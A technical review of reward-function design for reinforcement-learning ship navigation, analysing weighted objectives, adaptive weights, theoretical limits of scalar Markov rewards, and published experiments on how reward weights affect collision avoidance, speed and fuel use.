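Researchers call the utility of the average *scalarised expected return* (SER) and the average utility per voyage *expected scalarised return* (ESR). *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains that SER lets good episodes offset a bad one, while ESR scores each episode on its own totals. Ding and colleagues illustrate ESR with medical treatment, where patients care about their own outcome rather than the average, and SER with a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling overall. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same result, so the weights cannot express a preference for one over the other.

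A ship's reward needs to treat fuel and safety differently. An owner pays for fuel by the year, so a voyage that burns less can reasonably offset one that burns more, but passing one vessel at a very wide distance does not make up for a near miss with another.

A designer can often handle this without giving up the weighted sum, because the sum has to be linear in its terms, but the terms don't have to be linear in miles. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) lists each individual reward as a third place to apply a utility function. Suppose the safety term changes the clearance scores from 0, 4 and 10 to −20, 8 and 10, so that the first few units of clearance count for much more than the rest. With equal weights, the fuel saver now scores −5, the wide berth 5 and the compromise 6. The compromise scores highest for any fuel weight between about 0.33 and 0.82. This works because the ship can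 be penalized for a close pass at the moment it happens. A utility that depends on a voyage's total, such as fuel burned since departure, also requires the policy to observe the running total.

### Weights that change with the situation

Fixed weights apply equally in an empty ocean and in front of an oncoming ferry. The small boat trained by Meyer, Robinson and colleagues in 2019 had one path-following weight, λ, for the whole voyage. The 2020 agent of Meyer and colleagues, a simulated model ship trained to follow a path under the COLREGs, lowers λ when other ships come near. For each sensor reading *i* that detects a ship at distance $x_i$ in metres, it calculates

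$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(a - b\,x_i)},$$

with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.003 if the ship is moving towards the agent, and *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.005 if it is moving away. The smallest $\lambda_i$ then multiplies the whole path-following reward, so the most threatening ship sets the weight.

| Distance to the other ship | λ if it is approaching | λ if it is moving away |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 0.62 | 1.00 |
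| 1,000 m | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 500 m | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 100 m | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The penalty for closeness to each ship gets the complementary weight, 1 − $\lambda_i$, so it grows as the path reward shrinks.

The team found this necessary because the agent otherwise made weaker avoiding manoeuvres when it met a ship close to its path. With an approaching ship 500 metres away, leaving the path reduces the reward by about a thirteenth as much as it would at a weight of 1. Once that ship turns away or passes, the weight rises again, which encourages the agent to return to its route. Because the weight is the minimum over all ships, distant traffic cannot raise it, as it could if the weight were an average.

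However, varying the weight makes the reward much harder to analyse. There is no fixed trade-off between path-following and clearance, since the path weight is about 26 times higher when an approaching ship is 1,500 metres away than when it is 100 metres away. The agent's own steering also affects the weight, because it helps determine how close other ships come. The return is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the voyage totals, so maximising it no longer guarantees a policy on the Pareto front. A policy could do better than another on both totals and still have a lower return because it earned its path reward when λ was low.

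The path weight also jumps when the other ship's motion changes from approaching to receding, rising about eightfold at 500 metres. The paper appears to use the other ship's own velocity here, not its velocity relative to the agent. If so, a slow ship that the agent is overtaking counts as "moving away" even while the gap closes, and the path weight stays high.

Tuning is harder too. The reward's published settings list 20 constants, which the team chose by intuition and adjusted after watching tests. A version with fewer constants was harder to tune because a change meant for one kind of encounter affected the others. The team doesn't report a test comparing fixed and changing weights. In simulated runs among the islands of Froan in Norway, the agent sometimes met a ship in a narrow channel and got lost looking for another way round. The team attributes this to training in more open water.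 A path weight close to zero may have contributed, since the agent then loses little reward by leaving the path.

### The dispute over a single reward

All these designs produce a single reward number at each step. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising such a number could underlie intelligence in general. They thought one number could handle multiple objectives because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They saw methods designed specifically for multiple objectives as solutions to particular cases that would not usually generalise.

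Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations are too narrow because they miss solutions in the concave parts of the front and cannot represent a strict priority order. They also replied that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for single rewards, since a single reward is a list with one entry. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while one that has only received the sum has to learn again.

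Later proofs about *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, have made the disagreement more precise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. Suppose a harbour has a north and a south channel, and a ship must enter by one and leave by the other, in either order. A Markov reward gives points for each choice separately, so the totals for the two permitted combinations (north then south, south then north) add up to the same sum as the totals for the two forbidden ones (north both times, south both times). It therefore cannot score both permitted combinations above both forbidden ones. Adding the entry channel to the state solves the problem.

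*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several objectives, a weighted sum of the objectives produces that order too. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, judging a policy by its worst objective, or maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

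This supports Vamplew and colleagues, but how far depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate also show that, for any single deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A designer could get the compromise policy by rewarding the ship for copying that policy's every action, but would need to know the policy already. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test, which requires the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training seldom finds the optimal one.

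Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the designer's preferences. Their example is an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use, which is nearly the ship's problem. They proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions. Two of these matter most here:

- **Independence.** If a designer prefers one outcome to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome must not reverse the preference. Limits on averages can break this condition.
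- **Continuity.** Given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. A designer for whom no benefit justifies any added risk of collision breaks this condition.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such a "safety first" preference requires two numbers instead of one, with the second used only to break ties on the first. Few shipowners would want to apply this preference literally. Two routes almost never have exactly the same collision probability, so fuel and time would hardly ever affect the choice, and the ship would usually stay in port because that is the safest option.

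Much of the dispute goes away if the reward can depend on the whole voyage so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward at each step can then be the change in utility since the previous step. In the three-policy example, the total reward for each voyage would be the weaker of the ship's two scores, and the compromise would win with 4 against 0. One number per step is therefore enough for judging voyages one at a time, provided the policy can observe the relevant history, but in general it is not enough for strict priorities or for nonlinear goals about the average over many voyages. For ship design, the more pressing limit is the fixed weighted sum, which can express fewer goals than a single reward can.

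## What changing the weights does to behaviour

On an empty sea, a formula gives the effect of a reward weight on speed. When other vessels are present and the policy has to learn by trial and error, the effect has to be found by experiment. Two published studies have systematically varied the reward weights for a simulated boat. Both trade off avoiding obstacles against reaching a destination, and neither includes fuel in the reward.

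### One policy with an adjustable weight

In the earlier study, which Meyer and colleagues published in 2019, a small boat follows a path among 20 stationary obstacles in calm water. The reward for following the path has weight λ, and the penalties for closeness and collision have weight 1 − λ. The team drew a new λ at random for each training episode and gave the policy log₁₀ λ as an input. A single policy therefore learned to act under many weightings, and changing λ after training changes how cautiously it steers.

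The team tested nine values of λ on 100 randomly generated courses each.

| Path weight λ | Reached the goal | Mean distance from path | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 22.1 m | 325 s |
| 0.9 | 84% | 22.2 m | 324 s |
| 0.5 | 88% | 23.2 m | 341 s |
| 0.1 | 95% | 27.0 m | 343 s |
| 0.01 | 98% | 33.7 m | 359 s |
| 0.001 | 99% | 41.4 m | 387 s |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 54.8 m | 387 s |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 66.8 m | 401 s |
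| 0.000001 | 100% | 80.8 m | 387 s |

The first reductions in λ raise the success rate with little added deviation from the path. Going from 1 to 0.1 raises the rate by 8 percentage points and takes the boat 5 metres farther from its path on average. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 3 points and 7 metres. The next three tenfold cuts together add 2 points and 33 metres, and the last one adds 14 metres without raising the success rate.

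Even those last 2 percentage points may be due to chance. A policy that fails on 2% of courses would still complete 100 in a row about 13% of the time, so the test can't distinguish 98% from 100%. The distance from the path grows by 21 to 32% with each tenfold cut below 0.01. Judging from this table alone, a designer should probably stop near 0.01.

The results at both ends of the table are surprising. At λ = 1 the reward contains no penalty for closeness or collision, yet the boat still reached the goal 87% of the time, because crashing would have forfeited the remaining path reward. At λ = 0.000001 the boat earns less than 0.000002 points per step for following the path at full speed, so it has almost no incentive to finish, yet it finished every course. A policy trained only at that weight might have learned to sit still in open water, but this one probably carried over its path-following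 behaviour from episodes with larger weights.

It is unclear how often the policy was trained with small weights. The team drew −log₁₀ λ from a gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 2, but the 2 could be a scale or a rate. If it is a scale, about 58 of the 1,157 training episodes had a λ below one-millionth. If it is a rate, only about three had a λ below 0.001, and the bottom rows show the policy extrapolating to weights it had rarely been trained with.

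### Nine pairs of weights, trained separately

At RWTH Aachen University, Krautwig, Wans and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs*, varied two weights and trained a new policy for each combination. Their simulated boat is about 5 metres long and has to cross a circle to a target 120 metres away. The *course weight* $w_c$ multiplies a reward for moving towards the target. If χ is the angle between the boat's direction of travel and the direction of the target, the reward at each step is

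$$w_c\,\exp\left[5\left(\frac{1+\cos\chi}{2}-1\right)\right].$$

The boat gets the full weight for moving straight at the target, 72% of it for moving 30 degrees off, and 8% for moving at right angles, regardless of speed. The *obstacle weight* multiplies a penalty that rises steeply as the boat nears an obstacle, summed over all obstacles. The boat also gets 20 points for reaching the target and loses 20 for colliding or leaving the permitted area, but there is no penalty for running out of time.

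The team used three scenarios:

- **Buoys.** One to three stationary obstacles, with a limit of 300 steps and a permitted area 100 metres in radius.
- **One moving vessel.** It heads for the centre of the circle in a straight line at 0.25 to 2.25 metres per second, coming from ahead or from the right. The limits are the same.
- **Mixed traffic.** One buoy and two moving vessels, with a limit of 600 steps and an area 280 metres in radius.

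Each policy was trained for at least 800 episodes in one scenario and then tested there for 200 episodes. All nine policies for a scenario were tested on the same 200 situations. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the boat reached its target.

| Obstacle weight | Course weight | Buoys | One moving vessel | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 92.0% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
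| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 99.5% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 51.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 22.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 89.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |

The paper's abstract contrasts success rates from two different scenarios. The 22% for excessive caution comes from the buoy scenario, while the rate above 98% for balanced weights comes from mixed traffic. In mixed traffic, only one of the nine policies exceeded 98%, and the worst still succeeded 93% of the time.

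### Why the cautious boats didn't arrive

With an obstacle weight of 5, the boat never hit a buoy in 600 test episodes, but it often failed to reach its destination. It ran out of time in 44.5% of episodes with a course weight of 0.025, and left the permitted area in 78% with a course weight of 0.05.

The reward helps explain both failures. Krautwig and colleagues set the reward for success and the penalty for failure at 20 points each, so that they would far exceed anything the boat could gain or lose in one step. But the obstacle penalty applies at every step, so a boat that spends enough steps near a buoy loses more than the 20 points it would lose by leaving the area. Circling at a distance from the buoys until time runs out scores better still. The boat then loses nothing when the episode ends, and it collects on average 27% of the full course reward because the formula never goes below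 zero.

The paper's results section attributes these failures to a high obstacle weight relative to the course weight, but its conclusions attribute them to overemphasis on the course to the target. The figures better support the first explanation. At an obstacle weight of 5, raising the course weight from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 22% to 89%. Similarly, in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a study of cars, halving the weight on progress lowered the success rate, because the car needed some incentive to complete its avoidance manoeuvre.

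The ratio of the obstacle weight to the course weight can't fully explain the behaviour, though. Weights of 1 and 0.025 give a ratio of 40, and weights of 5 and 0.1 give a similar ratio of 50. But among the buoys, the first policy kept 30 metres away on average and succeeded 99.5% of the time, while the second kept 39 metres away and succeeded 89% of the time. The 20-point rewards for arriving and crashing stay fixed, so the larger weights count for more relative to them.

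With an obstacle weight of 1, success among the buoys is 99.5% at a course weight of 0.025, 67.5% at 0.05 and 99.0% at 0.1. The drop at 0.05 is probably due to chance in training, as there is no obvious reason for that value to be bad when 0.025 and 0.1 are both good. PPO starts from random network values and explores at random, so two runs with identical reward weights can produce different policies. Krautwig and colleagues don't report random seeds or say whether they trained any pair of weights more than once, so readers can't separate the effect of a weight from chance.

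An overcautious policy is less likely to fail in the other two scenarios. With one moving vessel, some test episodes needed no avoiding action. In mixed traffic, the boat had twice as many steps and nearly three times the radius to manoeuvre in, so a very cautious policy could take a long detour and still arrive within the time limit. The tester's choice of time limit can therefore determine whether the same overweighted penalty appears disastrous or harmless.

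### Speed against clearance

In mixed traffic, most of what the weights changed did not show up in the success rates. "Speed" here is the straight-line distance to the target divided by the time taken, so both detours and slowing down lower it.

| Obstacle weight | Course weight | Collisions | Mean speed | Mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 5.0% | 1.40 m/s | 23.1 m |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5% | 1.19 m/s | 27.3 m |
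| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0% | 1.01 m/s | 25.0 m |
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.5% | 1.22 m/s | 28.9 m |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 1.00 m/s | 37.5 m |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.0% | 0.73 m/s | 35.4 m |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0% | 0.67 m/s | 44.2 m |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2.0% | 0.96 m/s | 36.6 m |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.85 m/s | 33.1 m |

The fastest policy averaged 1.4 metres per second and passed 23 metres from the nearest obstacle. The most cautious averaged 0.67 metres per second and passed at 44 metres. At those speeds the crossing takes about 86 and 179 seconds, so the extra 21 metres of clearance added about a minute and a half. Each extra metre also adds more time as the obstacle weight increases. At a course weight of 0.025, raising the obstacle weight from 0.1 to 1 adds about 2 seconds per extra metre, and raising it from 1 to 5 adds about 5 seconds per extra metre.

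Clearance responds weakly to the weight. Averaged over the three course weights, a fiftyfold increase in the obstacle weight widened the closest distance by 15 metres among buoys, 20 metres with one moving vessel and 13 metres in mixed traffic. The boat also slowed down in all three. (The paper's text says that caution increased speed in the scenario with one moving vessel, but its own table has the average falling from about 1.8 to 1.4 metres per second.)

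The course weight had a less intuitive effect. In mixed traffic, at the two lower obstacle weights, the boat got slower each time the course weight went up. Discounting and the per-step course reward may explain this. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a perfectly aimed run of *T* steps that meets no obstacles has a return of about

$$100\,w_c + (20 - 100\,w_c)\cdot 0.99^{T}.$$

Only the second part depends on how long the run takes. Raising the course weight from 0.025 to 0.1 lowers its coefficient from 17.5 to 10, which shrinks the incentive to hurry by 43%. Other heading rewards favour slow voyages in the same way. This explanation isn't proven, and with one moving vessel the course weight made little difference to speed.

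Five of the nine policies in mixed traffic are also worse than another policy on both speed and clearance. For example, the policy with weights of 1 and 0.05 was faster and kept more clearance than the one with weights of 5 and 0.1. This is consistent with the guarantee that positive weights lead to the Pareto front, because training may not reach the best policy, and mean speed and closest distance aren't the terms in this reward.

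Krautwig and colleagues calculated speed and clearance only from episodes in which the boat reached its target. For the policy that succeeded 22% of the time among the buoys, the averages cover only 44 of 200 episodes. This also undermines the paper's remark that all the closest distances were large enough to be safe, because episodes that ended in a collision were excluded.

### What bad weather did to the same weights

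The team also tested a few policies from calm-water training in simulated wind and waves, with a mean wind of 6 metres per second. In mixed traffic, the collision rate of the policy with weights of 1 and 0.025 rose from 1.5% to 8.5%, higher than any of the nine weight pairs produced in calm water. After 400 more training episodes in bad weather, the rate fell to 1.0%. The team didn't give any policy 400 more episodes in calm water for comparison, so some of that improvement could come from the extra training rather than the exposure to bad weather.

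With one moving vessel, retraining helped less. The policy with both weights at 0.1 had a collision rate of 0% in calm water, 4.0% in bad weather and 1.5% after retraining. It also passed through a crossing point closer in time to the other vessel. A weight tuned in calm water therefore gives a different level of safety in rough water.

Other conditions were also easier than at sea. The simulator gave the policy the exact position and velocity of every obstacle, whereas a real vessel has to estimate these from noisy sensors. The moving vessels held their course and never gave way. The reward had no COLREGs term, but the boat always turned right in the example runs with one moving vessel, as the rules would usually require. Krautwig and colleagues attribute this to the layout, in which the other vessel always came from ahead or from the right. The distances and weights do not carry over directly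 from a 5-metre boat to a loaded ship.

### Different behaviour from the same weights

In their Indian Ocean study, Zhang and colleagues train four learning algorithms on the same reward and never vary its weights, which gives some idea of how much behaviour can differ when the weights are fixed. In the table, "PPO" is their own method, and the other three are algorithms they chose for comparison. The paper gives no unit for fuel, and a higher risk score means more danger.

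| Voyage | Algorithm | Return | Fuel | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, 21 hours | ABDDQN | 155.5 | 20.5 | 1.47 |
| | PPO | 154.0 | 18.0 | 0.89 |
| | DDPG | 150.4 | 33.5 | 1.84 |
| | A2C (did not arrive) | −82.0 | 13.1 | 7.50 |
| Case 2, 46 hours | ABDDQN | 298.0 | 36.2 | 5.54 |
| | PPO | 294.1 | 20.0 | 4.75 |
| | A2C | 287.2 | 21.5 | 3.95 |
| | DDPG | 279.4 | 21.0 | 5.06 |
| Case 3, 21 hours | ABDDQN | 155.0 | 20.9 | 2.33 |
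| | DDPG | 148.6 | 9.0 | 2.71 |
| | PPO | 145.0 | 28.6 | 2.14 |
| | A2C (did not arrive) | −100.7 | 35.2 | 7.26 |

Among the policies that arrived, the returns in each case lie within 7% of one another, but fuel use differs by a factor of 1.9 in case 1, 1.8 in case 2 and 3.2 in case 3. The returns are close because progress adds up to nearly the same total on every completed voyage. If the returns are plain sums, a return of 155 includes 30 points for arriving and at least 125 for progress. Every other policy that arrives also gets these points, so fuel and risk can change the return by only a few points.

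In case 1, the policy with the highest return burned more fuel and ran more risk than the runner-up. The paper says its own PPO policy was best on all three measures, but it came second on return, by 1.5 points. The extra risk should have lowered the top policy's return by about 0.6 points, and the extra fuel should have lowered it further, so that policy must have gained over 2 points elsewhere. It could have done this by stopping 1.4 miles deeper inside the arrival circle, or by taking a few fewer steps that ended farther from port, each of which is penalised 1 point. A shipowner would be unlikely to accept higher fuel use and more risk for either.

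Case 2 is worse. All four policies arrived, but the ABDDQN policy, which had the highest return, also had the highest fuel use and risk score. It burned 81% more fuel than the policy with the second-highest return. This wasn't a failure of the training algorithm, since ABDDQN was the best at maximising the reward it was given. In case 3, return and fuel use were barely related.

Failed voyages distort these comparisons further. In case 1, A2C used the least fuel in the group because it never completed the trip. In case 3 it also failed, but burned the most fuel of the four. Fuel totals are only comparable between ships that have covered the same distance, so a table that mixes completed and failed runs should at least give fuel per mile of progress toward the destination.

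Zhang and colleagues also retrained their PPO policy without the curriculum, the arrival circle that shrinks during training.

| Voyage | Training | Return | Fuel | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | With curriculum | 154.0 | 18.0 | 0.89 |
| | Without | 139.6 | 21.9 | 1.07 |
| Case 2 | With curriculum | 294.1 | 20.0 | 4.75 |
| | Without (did not arrive) | −708.8 | 49.0 | 3.27 |
| Case 3 | With curriculum | 145.0 | 28.6 | 2.14 |
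| | Without | 150.0 | 19.6 | 5.90 |

The curriculum clearly helped in the first two cases. In the third, training without it gave a slightly higher return and used 32% less fuel, but the risk score was nearly three times as high. The paper describes the fuel difference as slight and does not address the difference in return. In case 2, the failed run has the lower risk score, so a ship that doesn't arrive can have low risk as well as low fuel use.

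These comparisons rest on one voyage per case, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. Still, changing the training method while keeping the same algorithm and weights shifted fuel use by a third and risk by a factor of almost three. Someone who trained one policy at each of several fuel weights could therefore see differences of that size even if the weights had no effect.

### Switching terms on and off

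Zhao, Yu and Fu trained a simulated tanker to avoid one ship and return to its route. They compared six reward designs containing different terms, all using the same algorithm, PPO. Each term was either present at a set value or absent, so the experiment is coarser than varying a weight, but it shows what each term does.

The clearest results are for the angle between the ship's course and its route when it gets back to the route. The table gives the average angle over 100 tests.

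| Reward | Crossing | Head-on | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival only | 15.0° | 18.5° | 12.7° |
| Plus a bonus for arriving on course | 6.6° | 7.0° | 6.2° |
| Plus rewards for staying near the route | 19.2° | 24.1° | 17.8° |
| Plus rewards for staying near it and on course | 7.0° | 6.2° | 5.1° |

The last two designs also penalise collision risk at each step. A 5-point bonus for finishing within 15 degrees of the right course cut the average course error by half or more, with almost no change in the share of runs without a collision. Staying near the route and being on the right course are both part of following it, but rewarding nearness increased the course error by 4 to 6 degrees, probably because the ship learned to get back to the line quickly and so met it at a steeper angle.

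A bonus of up to 5 points for early arrival had very little effect. It shortened the average run by less than 4 seconds out of about 350, and by only 0.03 seconds in overtaking encounters without step-by-step rewards. Some row labels in the paper's table of times appear to be wrong, so these comparisons match the rows by success rate. Saving a second adds very little reward compared with the 10 points for arriving safely. Even with a larger weight, the policy could hardly have gone faster, because it controlled only the rudder.

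Rates of collision-free arrival ranged from 87% to 98% across the designs and encounters, so the lowest was slightly below the paper's claim of over 90% throughout. No design was best in all three encounters, and with 100 tests each, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### No test of a fuel weight in traffic

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary a fuel or emissions weight for a ship among other vessels and measure the result. This is surprising because many papers present their reward as a balance between safety and fuel.

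Several studies come close to testing how these weights affect behaviour. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation*, include fuel, travel time and wind in a reward for routing ships through the Gulf of St. Lawrence. They represent traffic as a map of where ships have sailed in the past, so the simulated ship never has to avoid another vessel. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* includes an energy term in the reward for a vessel that collects floating waste, and describes all the reward's parameters as "meticulously tuned". The *JaxNaviSim* benchmark places the controlled ship among other vessels, but its standard reward has fixed weights and no fuel term.

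The closest thing to a before-and-after test at sea involves an underwater vehicle. *Toward 6-DOF Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Energy-Aware Position Control* (2025) compares a policy that has no penalty for thruster use to one that gives this penalty a weight of 0.3. The second policy also has smaller weights on heading error and on sudden changes in thrust, so any of the three changes could explain a difference in behaviour. The task is to hold a position, with no traffic.

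*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) varies the weight between propellant and collision risk for satellites. When collision risk has zero weight, the best policy is never to move, which works because a satellite stays in orbit without burning propellant. A ship has to burn fuel to arrive, so its response to a fuel weight should be more complicated. Heavy trucks are a closer match. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare (2026) trained one policy to trade safety, energy and driver cost against one another in simulated traffic. But trucks keep to lanes and can brake within seconds, so the results don't give a ship designer usable numbers.

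A heavier fuel weight could make the ship either safer or less safe. It slows the ship down, which gives it more time to react and lowers the speed at which it closes on others. It also increases the penalty for each detour, which favours small, late turns and close passes. In the 240-mile example voyage, turning for the other ship and then catching up takes only about 0.2 tonnes of fuel out of 20, so the effect on detours might be small. But where a risk score doesn't count a close pass, as that of Zhang and colleagues sometimes doesn't, even a small fuel saving would give the close pass the higher reward.

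Settling this would take a larger experiment than those described here. It would need several training runs at each weight to average out luck, and far more test voyages because collisions are rare. Distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 voyages per policy, more than ten times as many as Krautwig and colleagues ran.

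## Tests that expose a badly weighted reward

Measuring the effect of a weight can take thousands of simulated voyages, but a designer can catch some bad weights beforehand with a little arithmetic. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for a reward function and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They examined 10 of the papers closely, writing to the authors for details missing from the text. None of the checks is specific to roads, so they work for ships too.

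### The eight checks

| Check | What the designer asks | Ship example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of behaving instead of a result? | A flat penalty for each step that ends farther from port |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank two voyages as people would? | A collision halfway against a day in port |
| Indifference point | At what collision rate does sailing stop being worthwhile? | +20 for arriving, −20 for colliding |
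| Loopholes | Does bad behaviour by a trained policy raise its return? | A lateness rule that favours sailing away from port |
| Missing objectives | Which outcomes have no term? | Underwater noise |
| Redundant objectives | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | A time penalty plus a lateness penalty |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the team adjust the reward until the policy looked right? | Weights changed after watching test runs |
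| Incomplete description | Could another team rebuild the task? | A fuel penalty per step, with no step length |

A reward that fails any of the first four tests is faulty, while one that fails any of the last four may be faulty and needs a closer look.

The driving papers did poorly. In 13 of the 19, the reward function scored how the car drove as well as the results. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a run.

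Those results describe the field around 2020. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar habits in a later set of driving papers. Most rewards added their terms without weights, and others used hand-tuned weights. Nine papers left out passenger comfort, and the rewards consistently ignored fuel economy. The review found only one validation method, the eight checks, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider impractical to do by hand in complex settings. The two reviews share several papers, so the second is only partly independent evidence, and neither covers ships.

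### A collision halfway, or a day in port

The preference check compares two journeys that everyone would rank the same way: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

Zhang and colleagues' reward has the same fault. Halfway through the 240-mile example voyage, a ship has earned 180 points for progress. The printed reward has no separate collision penalty, so a ship that collides there loses only what the risk score deducts on the way to impact, about 8 points with one-minute steps and no other traffic. A ship that stays in port scores about zero until the deadline, then loses 24 points per step if the run continues. The fuel penalty would have to exceed about 172 points before staying in port scored better, and the published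 returns suggest that it is far smaller.

The progress term is harmless when both ships arrive, but it causes the problem here because a ship that collides halfway keeps half of the points, while a ship that stays in port gets none. The potential-based version avoids this because, without discounting, it adds the same total to a voyage however it ends.

A single pair of voyages can reveal a gross fault in a reward, but not how often the reward ranks voyages correctly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for how well a reward's ranking of sets of trajectories matches a person's. According to the paper, the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe.

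### The collision rate at which sailing breaks even

A reward can rank a collision below staying in port and still tolerate far too many collisions. To find out, a designer compares a safe option with a gamble. Let $G_{\text{port}}$ be the return for staying in port, $G_{\text{arrive}}$ the return for a successful voyage and $G_{\text{collide}}$ the return for one that ends in a collision. If the voyage succeeds with probability *p*, the two options are worth the same when

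$$G_{\text{port}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{collide}},$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{port}} - G_{\text{collide}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{collide}}}.$$

This *p* is the indifference point. If a policy succeeds less often than this, staying in port earns a higher average return.

Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points of the nine driving rewards into kilometres per collision. None of the rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

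The table applies the formula to three rewards for vessels, counting only the points awarded at the end of a run.

| Reward | Arrival | Collision | Staying put | Collisions at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating the Trade-Offs* | +20 | −20 | 0 | 1 in 2 voyages |
| *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* | +200 | −300 | −50 | 1 in 2 voyages |
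| *JaxNaviSim* | +200 | −20 | 0 | 10 in 11 voyages |

In the first row, the boat crosses 120 metres of water. At break-even, it completes one crossing for every one that ends in a collision halfway, so it collides once every 180 metres. The second reward penalises a collision more heavily than it rewards arrival, but it also deducts 50 points for running out of time. Without that deduction, the break-even rate would be two collisions in five voyages.

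Rewards at each step also move the break-even point. Suppose the boat in *Navigating the Trade-Offs* earns 10 points for its course over a full crossing and 5 if it collides halfway. Its return is then 30 for arriving and −15 for colliding, so it breaks even at two collisions in three voyages. Penalties for passing close to obstacles lower the break-even collision rate.

Discounting, which Knox and colleagues leave out, also affects the break-even collision rate. On a 200-step voyage with γ = 0.99, a 20-point penalty halfway counts for 7.3 points at departure, while a 20-point bonus on arrival counts for 2.7, so the break-even rate is about one collision in four voyages.

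A designer should also check whether a collision ends the run, as the *JaxNaviSim* results show. In one region, the policy that reached its goal most often did so in 96.7% of runs and had a collision rate of 20.5%. These figures total more than 100%, so some runs must have included both. If training also lets a ship continue after a collision, colliding and then arriving earns 180 points, so sailing scores better than staying put however often the ship collides. This also holds for Zhang and colleagues' reward, because even a voyage that ends in a collision halfway scores better than staying in port.

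### The penalty that real collision rates imply

Casualty statistics give a rough idea of how large the penalty would have to be. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* reports 147 casualties and incidents a year per 1,000 EU-flagged cargo ships. That figure also includes events such as injuries and fires, so the collision rate must be lower.

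UK data are the best available guide to what share of incidents are collisions. According to the Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*, UK investigators recorded 67 collisions in a year when incidents involved 907 vessels. That is about 7%, although it mixes a count of events with a count of vessels. Applying that share to the EU rate gives about 11 collisions a year per 1,000 cargo ships, or one per ship every 92 years.

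Neither source gives a rate per voyage, so the designer has to assume how many voyages a ship makes in a year. If the collision rate per voyage is *q*, arrival earns *R* points and staying in port earns nothing, the break-even collision penalty is

$$C = R\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

| Assumption | Collisions | Penalty if arrival earns 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even rate of the published reward | 1 in 2 voyages | 20 |
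| Every incident is a collision, 100 voyages a year | 1 in 680 | 13,600 |
| 7% are collisions, 25 voyages a year | 1 in 2,300 | 46,000 |
| 7% are collisions, 100 voyages a year | 1 in 9,200 | 184,000 |

Even the lowest of the three estimates is 680 times the published penalty. The exact figure is much less certain, because it depends on the number of voyages and on combining statistics from different fleets.

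Matching the penalty to the real collision rate is also a strict standard. With a penalty of 184,000, a ship exactly as safe as today's would gain nothing by sailing. Governments let ships sail at today's collision rate, so they evidently consider that better than keeping them in port.

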